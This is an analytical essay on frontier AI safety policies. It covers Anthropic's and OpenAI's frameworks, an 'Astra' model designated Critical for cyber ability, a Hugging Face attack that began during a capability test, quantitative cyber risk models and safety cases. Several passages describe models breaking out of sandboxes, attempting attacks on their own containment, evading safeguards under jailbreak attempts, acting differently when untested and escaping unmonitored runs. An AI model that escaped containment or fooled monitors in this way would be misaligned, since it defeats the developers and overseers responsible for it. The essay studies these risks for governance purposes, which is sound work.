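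The scores depend heavily on the criteria, which come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos is also one of the raters. Aviation regulators had accident records to work from, so a low score on risk analysis may partly reflect how little is known about AI. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

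That excuse is weaker for governance, where the gap between the median and the best practice is largest. Appointing an executive to oversee risk requires no new science, yet the median score for this was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues rated what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were. A company with careful staff but few written commitments would score badly. Written commitments still matter a great deal to regulators and outside critics, because they are what a company can be held to.

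### Anthropic gives up its pause commitment

Anthropic's high score predates a major rewrite of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

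Version 3.0, of February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

The rewrite also dropped cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as an ability for Anthropic to investigate, but without a threshold that triggered safeguards. Anthropic still has a usage policy and does other safety work, but the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no level of hacking skill at which the company must act.

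Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful one could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Whether that argument works depends on how rivals react to a pause. Suppose a careful developer's model carries a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a careless rival's carries 1 in 1,000. If the careful developer withdraws and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by about 9 per cent. But if the rival gains customers and hurries its next model, its own risk could plausibly rise by more than a tenth, which would increase the total. If the two developers had started with equal risks, the rival's risk would have to more than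 double for the total to increase. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that is much safer than its competitors, though developers' judgements of this may be biased in their own favour.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy, says that some people will probably be upset at the loss of "hard commitments". It argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that the original promise was weaker than many readers had thought, and that outsiders should be equally cautious about other companies' promises.

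Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay development depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has fallen behind them. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest.

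In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It has since taken a similar step, delaying the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. This shows that a company may slow down without having promised to, but nobody could have relied on the delay beforehand.

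### Redefining a threshold or the safeguards behind it

Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Anthropic explains the arithmetic with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient:

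3 × 3 = 9

Two such years' progress in one year would then be

9 × 9 = 81

so the doubled rate corresponds to an 81-fold improvement in a year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The second revision covers cases where AI tools greatly speed up research while something else slows it down. If a chip shortage cancelled out the tools' benefit, the overall pace of progress would stay constant, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend might continue. That is reasonable while the shortage lasts, but progress could speed up sharply once more chips arrived, and the safeguards might not be ready.

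A developer can also leave a threshold alone and change the safeguards it triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make known biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards, and that only a few employees would be capable of theft. Eight days after the change, it put the ASL-3 protections into force for the first time. The reasoning may be sound, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was relaxing a requirement it could not meet.

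### When rivals have weaker safeguards

OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind has warned that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them.

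This is a claim about marginal risk. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, refusing the same help to everyone else may prevent little harm and inconvenience many honest users. But several developers can reason this way. Once the least careful company releases its model, a second can relax its standards toward that company's, and a third can then cite both. Each change may add little to the existing risk, but together they can leave the public much worse off. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards collectively.

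Anthropic has a procedural check on this kind of reasoning. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the company's risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Outsiders would then at least know that the company was relying on its rivals' behaviour.

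OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its model passed a limit. Under shared standards, a developer that took more precautions would no longer be at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

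Developers would need a common measure to set shared limits, and OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers already use this broad measure during training, but it does little to measure any particular danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories would be hard to compare, and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

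### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical cyber threshold in August 2026. A new model, Astra, performed well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

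The developer made the cautious choice by acting before it was certain. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a developer that waited for proof could spend months working with a dangerous model under ordinary safeguards.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach to increasingly capable models. In the 2025 version, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced this update after losing confidence that Astra was below that level.

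OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software. Astra did much better on it than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

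These results are strong evidence of unusual ability, but the definition refers to exploits of every severity in "many" critical systems, so someone had to judge whether they were enough. OpenAI resolved the doubt by choosing the stricter label, whereas Boeing chose a more lenient one when it classified a failure of MCAS. The designation brought delays and closer scrutiny, so the framework seems to have influenced OpenAI's behaviour.

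OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for it to release the model. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI was therefore willing to make the product less convenient to reduce the risk.

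The published evidence for the safeguards is harder to translate into a level of risk. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made five would have about a 36 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Refusal is only one layer of protection, and separate classifiers and monitors may catch what gets through. To estimate the remaining risk, OpenAI would also need to know how often all the layers fail together.

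OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when it faced very hard or impossible tasks. The previous model, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. As with failure-free hours of software, the absence of attempts supports only a limited claim. If a model made no attempts in 300 tests, for example, we could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was below about 1 in 100, but only in situations like those tested.

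Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. In August, OpenAI stopped work that did not meet its new controls but continued smaller-scale work that did.

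OpenAI could argue that the new controls were the missing standard, or that it had not yet designated Astra as Critical. The second argument is weaker, because the Frontier Governance Framework describes OpenAI treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A critic could reply to the first argument that OpenAI wrote the standard while already developing the model, then judged for itself that it had met the standard. The framework does not require an outsider to settle the question.

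### The Hugging Face incident and the testing stage

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of hacking ability, so the danger came from OpenAI's own process for assessing its models' risks. The attack did not involve Astra.

Under the Preparedness Framework, testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because otherwise they would underestimate what an attacker could do with it. Testing dangerous abilities can therefore be riskier than ordinary use unless the test environment is secure. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

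OpenAI's framework covered part of this stage. For High models, it required security controls during development, including isolating workloads and dividing up networks. OpenAI also warned in the framework, more than a year before this failure, that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might bypass the systems meant to contain it.

OpenAI's framework had narrower requirements for controlling a model's own behaviour. It called for High-standard safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI could also choose to apply the framework to a model partway through development, but only if its forecasts suggested the model might pose a severe risk at that stage. A developer that underestimated a model would therefore have less reason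 to examine it early.

OpenAI underestimated the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Pachocki said this was why monitoring had not been running on it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Boehm acknowledged this weakness in the spiral model, where a team directs its effort according to its own view of the risks and can neglect a danger it has misjudged.

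The Frontier Governance Framework would have added little, because it applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and to only some internal uses. Anthropic's policy could leave a similar gap. Its regular risk reports cover all publicly deployed models, but they cover an internally deployed model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. A model still undergoing its first tests might not be covered.

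OpenAI has since extended its controls to earlier stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. It has also introduced safety cases and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

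These reviews are transition criteria, much like Boehm's milestones, and would make it harder to overlook a whole stage of work. At each one, OpenAI's staff ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The company still decides how much risk can remain for the protections to count as sufficient.

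## Deriving a numerical threshold from a model of risk

A developer could choose a limit on harm in advance, rather than judging at each review how much remaining risk is acceptable. It would then estimate the harm that an AI model with given abilities would cause, and set its capability thresholds where the estimate reaches the limit. Researchers have recently tried this with actual figures, most fully for cyber attacks.

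### Risk thresholds that inform decisions without making them

Koessler and colleagues describe a procedure in which a company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its AI models against it.

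Deriving thresholds from a model of risk lets a company compare different dangers in a common unit. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately might accept ten times as much expected harm from one as from the other without noticing.

Koessler and colleagues oppose using risk thresholds to decide releases mechanically, because the estimates are too unreliable. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company might also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the estimated risk, if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This discretion is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also gives a company that wants to launch a product a defensible reason to ignore an estimate it dislikes.

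Whoever sets the threshold must also say what it covers. American regulators once applied a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced the separate limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same. A company that divided cyber attacks into twenty scenarios and allowed each one the full limit would be accepting a total risk of up to twenty times the limit.

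### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to build such a risk model and applies the method to cyber attacks.

They start by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set of plausible and representative ones. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses nine scenarios refined with four cybersecurity experts.

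The risk model then breaks each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

In the third step, they estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past incidents where possible. An expert then reviews the estimates. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

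Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year. They have to get into a network, spread through it and extract a payment, with chances of 50, 40 and 50 per cent. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of completing the attack is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The groups make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 100 times. If each success costs the victim $1 million, the baseline harm is $100 million a year.

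The fourth step is to choose evidence about the AI model's abilities, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The benchmark must be relevant to the scenario and hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks.

In the fifth step, experts estimate how the quantities would change with the hardest task the AI model can solve. For example, they might estimate a criminal group's chance of developing a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. They do this for about five levels. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and revise them. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also experimented with using language models to simulate experts.

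In the ransomware example, the experts might think that an AI model would attract 20 more groups, let each group make 15 attempts, and raise the chances of the first two steps to 60 and 50 per cent. The groups would then make 1,800 attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, and cause $270 million of harm, $170 million more than without the model. The number of groups, the attempts per group and the chance of success would each rise by half or less, but together these increases would nearly triple the harm.

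The last step is to combine the experts' ranges instead of their best guesses. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly picks a value from each range and multiplies the values. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that the added damage exceeds $500 million a year", which can be compared with a risk threshold.

### The harm from a model that can attack a company network

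Anterola and colleagues used a simpler version of this method in July 2026 to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For each kind of cyber attack, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm expected without AI:

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

They add up the results for all kinds of attack, then multiply them by a number that depends on how the company releases the AI model. The multiplier is 1 if any customer can buy access over the internet, and 2 if anyone can download the model, because people can then copy it and remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers have access, the multiplier is 0.001 for the least skilled criminals and 0.09 for the most capable states, which are better at posing as legitimate customers.

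For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues use an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report the crime, and Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound.

They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large firms, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each:

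50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

The evidence about AI comes from a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The table shows results for four AI models that could each use up to 100 million tokens of text.

| AI model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
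| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues therefore give attacks on large firms that use Mythos Preview a 60 per cent chance of success. They assume that public access to the model would lead to 10 per cent more of these attacks, so the added harm is

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

For all ten kinds of attack, the total is $67.9 billion a year. To keep it under $1 billion, the company would have to reduce exposure to

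1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with public access. If the baseline were $100 billion, 7.4 per cent would be low enough, and if it were $1 trillion, the company would have to reach 0.7 per cent.

The 1.5 per cent is a target for auditors to check. A company would need evidence that its vetting, monitoring and refusals together remove 98.5 per cent of the exposure, including through stolen accounts and front companies. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion of added harm, but they caution that nobody has measured whether real safeguards work that well.

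### How much of the calculation is guesswork

Most of the inputs are the authors' own guesses, as they acknowledge. They took the $500 billion baseline from earlier research and the completion rates from tests. They chose the baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack so that these would add up to $500 billion, and they also chose how many attacks AI would add, most of the success rates, and all the multipliers for release.

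Even the 60 per cent success rate is uncertain, because a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one. Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for the separate steps of a similar attack and get 8.4 per cent. With that figure, attacks on large firms, including data theft as well as ransomware, would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The total depends little on the ability to break into company networks. Phishing, simple malware and other common crimes account for $49.65 billion of it. According to Anterola and colleagues, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion if it helped as much with the simpler crimes. If the limit for public access were $1 billion a year, that amount would be about fifty times the limit.

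The calculation also counts only additional attacks. If existing attackers used Mythos Preview too, and their success rate against large firms rose from 50 to 60 per cent, they would do another $30 billion of damage under the calculation's assumptions. But the calculation also ignores AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

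The $1 billion limit comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, where it refers to property damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total that includes nearly 2 million successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each, none of which comes close to the catastrophe the law describes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. But no legislature has endorsed their limit, because none has decided that $1 billion a year of additional cybercrime worldwide is too much.

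### A trigger that a single success can meet

Anterola and colleagues want a company to strengthen its safeguards once its AI model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of the dollar figures. They calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of success rates reasonably compatible with the test results, and the model meets the trigger if the lower end of that range is above zero.

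In the usual 95 per cent version, the lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. For one success in ten trials, this rate *p* satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. With no successes, the lower end is zero by definition.

| Completed attacks in 10 trials | Lower end | Upper end | Trigger met? |
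|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.8% | No |
| 1 | 0.25% | 44.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5% | 55.6% | Yes |

A model with a true success rate of zero could never complete the attack, so a single success puts the lower end of the interval above zero, however many trials there are. The rule is therefore met whenever the model completes the attack at least once. This means the decision still depends on a single noisy result, which Anterola and colleagues say they chose the rule to avoid.

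A rule that the lower end must exceed 5 per cent would require three completions in ten trials. Mythos Preview would meet it, but GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero partly because they would have to defend any other figure. Zero is easier to explain, but choosing it is also a decision about how much ability is too much.

The result depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of completing it at least once in ten trials and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could therefore run fewer trials, unless the rule fixed the number beforehand. Even then, a model that never completed the attack in ten trials might have a true success rate as high as about 31 per cent, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

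The computing budget matters for a similar reason. The models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens, and the tests showed no sign of this levelling off at 100 million. A model that fails with that budget might succeed with a larger one, which a well-funded attacker could afford. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens and also fix the software that connects the model to its tools, because otherwise two developers could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions.

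Anterola and colleagues published the trigger about three months after GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both met it. They also propose higher levels, which matter more for newer models. These levels cover finding flaws independently and breaking into well-defended targets.

### No figure for biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but measure harm in casualties. They could not derive a threshold from it, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no useful records of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check the estimates against actual attacks.

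There is also no suitable test of AI models. Some tests cover only planning and scientific knowledge, and the best models already score close to the maximum on several of them. Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the twofold increase Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance.

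Anterola and colleagues argue that help with planning may not raise the risk much while the laboratory work remains difficult. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack properly and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the rest, perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is still very low. But if a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths per attempt would rise from 50 to 100. Whether that is a small increase depends on how much harm people are willing to accept. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are making the later stages easier.

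They specify that a future threshold would need expert estimates, with ranges, for each stage, and evidence that AI helps with the difficult laboratory stages. This shows researchers what to study next, but it doesn't give a number to a company that is now deciding whether to release an AI model.

### A rate of progress for automated research

AI that automated AI research could make many dangers worse, but there is no single path to harm for researchers to model and no precedent. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on the speed of progress, which an AI model crosses if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the past trend for at least three months.

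They chose this level to fit the thresholds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already published. Progress at five times the normal rate for three months puts a company one year ahead of the trend:

(5 − 1) × 0.25 years = 1 year

Doubling the rate for a whole year, which was Anthropic's criterion, has the same effect:

(2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year

The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score on its own version of the index rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, and Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

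Outsiders can check this arithmetic from published scores, which is an advantage over a company's private judgement. But the threshold detects an acceleration only after it has happened, and can't show whether AI or something else, such as more computing power, caused it. The threshold also isn't tied to an amount of harm. Anterola and colleagues looked for a level that the companies had already implicitly accepted, so if the companies' thresholds are too lax, this one is too.

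### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine the difficulties. The most basic is that there are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Records of ordinary cybercrime are more useful, but damage estimates vary between sources, and the records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also find it harder to measure what attackers could do without it.

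Jackson and colleagues reply that a risk model only has to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can at least be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much cybercrime and losses barely change, the modelers have good reason to revise it, whereas a warning of "significantly" more crime would be much harder to refute. Predictions can be checked this way for common crimes, but not for catastrophes that are too rare to count.

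Experts also disagree, and the result can depend on how researchers combine their answers. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a severe incident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000. A company with a limit of 1 in 500 would fail under the first method and pass under the second.

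Language models are a doubtful substitute for the experts. In tests by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the approach is circular, since AI would be helping to judge the danger of AI.

Researchers can respond to disagreement by building several risk models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the results are similar, people can have more confidence in them, and if they differ, researchers can find out which assumption is responsible. The models may also give the same answer about which safeguard would help most, even when their estimates of total harm are far apart. That helps a company choose between safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough.

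Detailed calculations can also look more accurate than they are. Most risk models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Murray and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that they do not account for the extra criminals whom a higher chance of success might attract. Participants in the workshop often preferred simpler models that aim only for the right order of magnitude. Researchers can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. Anterola and colleagues varied their baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion and found that public access to Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm at any value in that range.

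Rare, extreme events also make the average harm hard to estimate. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but a researcher who studied 100 of the attacks at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the extreme one and estimating the average at $1 million. Murray and colleagues admit that their method probably underestimates the total risk when harm is distributed like this, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. This is reasonable, but it requires separate estimates for the events with the fewest records.

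Risk models also leave out every scenario that the modelers did not choose or imagine. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound above the limit can show that an AI model is too dangerous. To show that a model is safe enough, a developer needs an upper bound, because the missing scenarios might push the total risk over the limit. An upper bound is much harder to defend for a technology with so many uses.

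### Choosing the harm level

Even a perfect risk model would need a limit from somewhere else. The figures of Anterola and colleagues can be used to show this. On their assumptions, the yearly harm that an AI model adds with public access, in billions of dollars, is about

49.9 + 30*p*

where *p* is its completion rate on the simulated attack. If only vetted customers have access, the harm is about

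0.154 + 0.27*p*

Solving these equations for *p* turns a limit on harm into a limit on ability.

| Chosen limit on added harm per year | Highest completion rate with public access | Highest completion rate with vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | Exceeds the limit even at 0% | Exceeds the limit even at 0% |
| $0.2 billion | Exceeds the limit even at 0% | 17% |
| $0.3 billion | Exceeds the limit even at 0% | 54% |
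| $1 billion | Exceeds the limit even at 0% | 100% |
| $55 billion | 17% | 100% |
| $65 billion | 50% | 100% |

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both accept these equations, and each has an AI model that completes the attack 20 per cent of the time. Alder chooses a limit of $0.3 billion, which allows it to release its model to vetted customers, while Birch chooses a limit of $0.2 billion, which does not. They agree about the evidence and the arithmetic, so more research on cyber attacks would not necessarily settle their disagreement.

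Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries had set limits mostly by copying one another or looking at the risks people already accept, and more rarely by weighing costs against benefits. In one survey the paper cites, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

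A cost-benefit analysis for AI would have to compare things as different as medical discoveries and deaths from cyber attacks. Maritime regulators faced a simpler version of this problem. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a company may earn little from a scientific advance that helps millions of people.

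Whoever sets the limit must also decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and whether it is worse to block a safe AI model or to release a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgements.

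## Safety cases and outside audits

A developer has to show that its model stays within the chosen limit on harm. Companies in nuclear power and other safety-critical industries often use a safety case for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A reviewer can ask whether each claim in the argument is true, not only whether the company followed a process.

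### A small safety case

Suppose Alder, one of the two hypothetical developers, wants to sell a model with strong hacking skills to vetted customers for one year. The top claim of its safety case is that selling the model this way is acceptably safe. Alder has to define "acceptably safe" before it can argue for the claim, so it uses the limit it chose at the start, which is at most a 1 in 100 chance of a severe incident per year.

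Nobody can directly observe whether the top claim is true, so Alder divides it into sub-claims about how a severe incident could happen and supports each with evidence. The figures in the table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Highest yearly chance of a severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers will rarely get dangerous help | Testers spent 200 hours trying to get around the safeguards | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient than the testers | 4 in 10,000 |
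| Thieves are unlikely to steal the model | A security firm tried to break in and failed | No employee will help a thief | 2 in 10,000 |
| The model is unlikely to attack anyone on its own | It made no attempt in 3,000 tests | It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | 3 in 10,000 |
| Other routes to severe harm are unlikely | Outside experts looked for more and found none that seemed likely | The experts have not missed a major route | 1 in 10,000 |
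| **Total** | | | **10 in 10,000** |

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Alder can therefore add up the last column without assuming that the four routes are independent. The total is 1 in 1,000, which is within Alder's limit.

A reviewer can now question each row. In the third row, 3,000 tests without an attempt give 95 per cent confidence that the model attempts an attack in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such situations. If customers put it in a million similar situations a year, it could make up to 1,000 attempts. To keep the yearly chance of a severe incident at 3 in 10,000, Alder would also have to show that no more than about 3 in 10 million attempts would cause one. Alder has offered no evidence for this further sub-claim. The reviewer could not have found this gap if Alder had published only its overall estimate of 1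 in 1,000.

### The criterion in the top claim

Birch could use the same evidence and sub-claims as Alder's safety case and still fail to support the top claim, because Birch's limit is 1 in 10,000.

Other wordings of the top claim also require a developer to know how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates being "safe enough" with not posing "unacceptable risk". In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to slow or stop its work when proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk".

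A safety case makes this decision hard to hide. In its framework, a developer can promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk and describe its safeguards at length without defining "sufficiently". In a safety case, everything else supports the top claim, so a reviewer who finds "acceptably" undefined can send the document back. Alder would have to write down 1 in 100 and explain why the public should accept it. But this works only if the reviewer insists on a definition, and a developer that reviews its own safety case may not.

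### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

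The documentation should cover three kinds of protection. The first is alignment training, in which the developer tries to make the model act as intended, partly by removing training tasks that reward cheating. The second is containment, which restricts what the model can reach. The third is live monitoring, with an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds" for this. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

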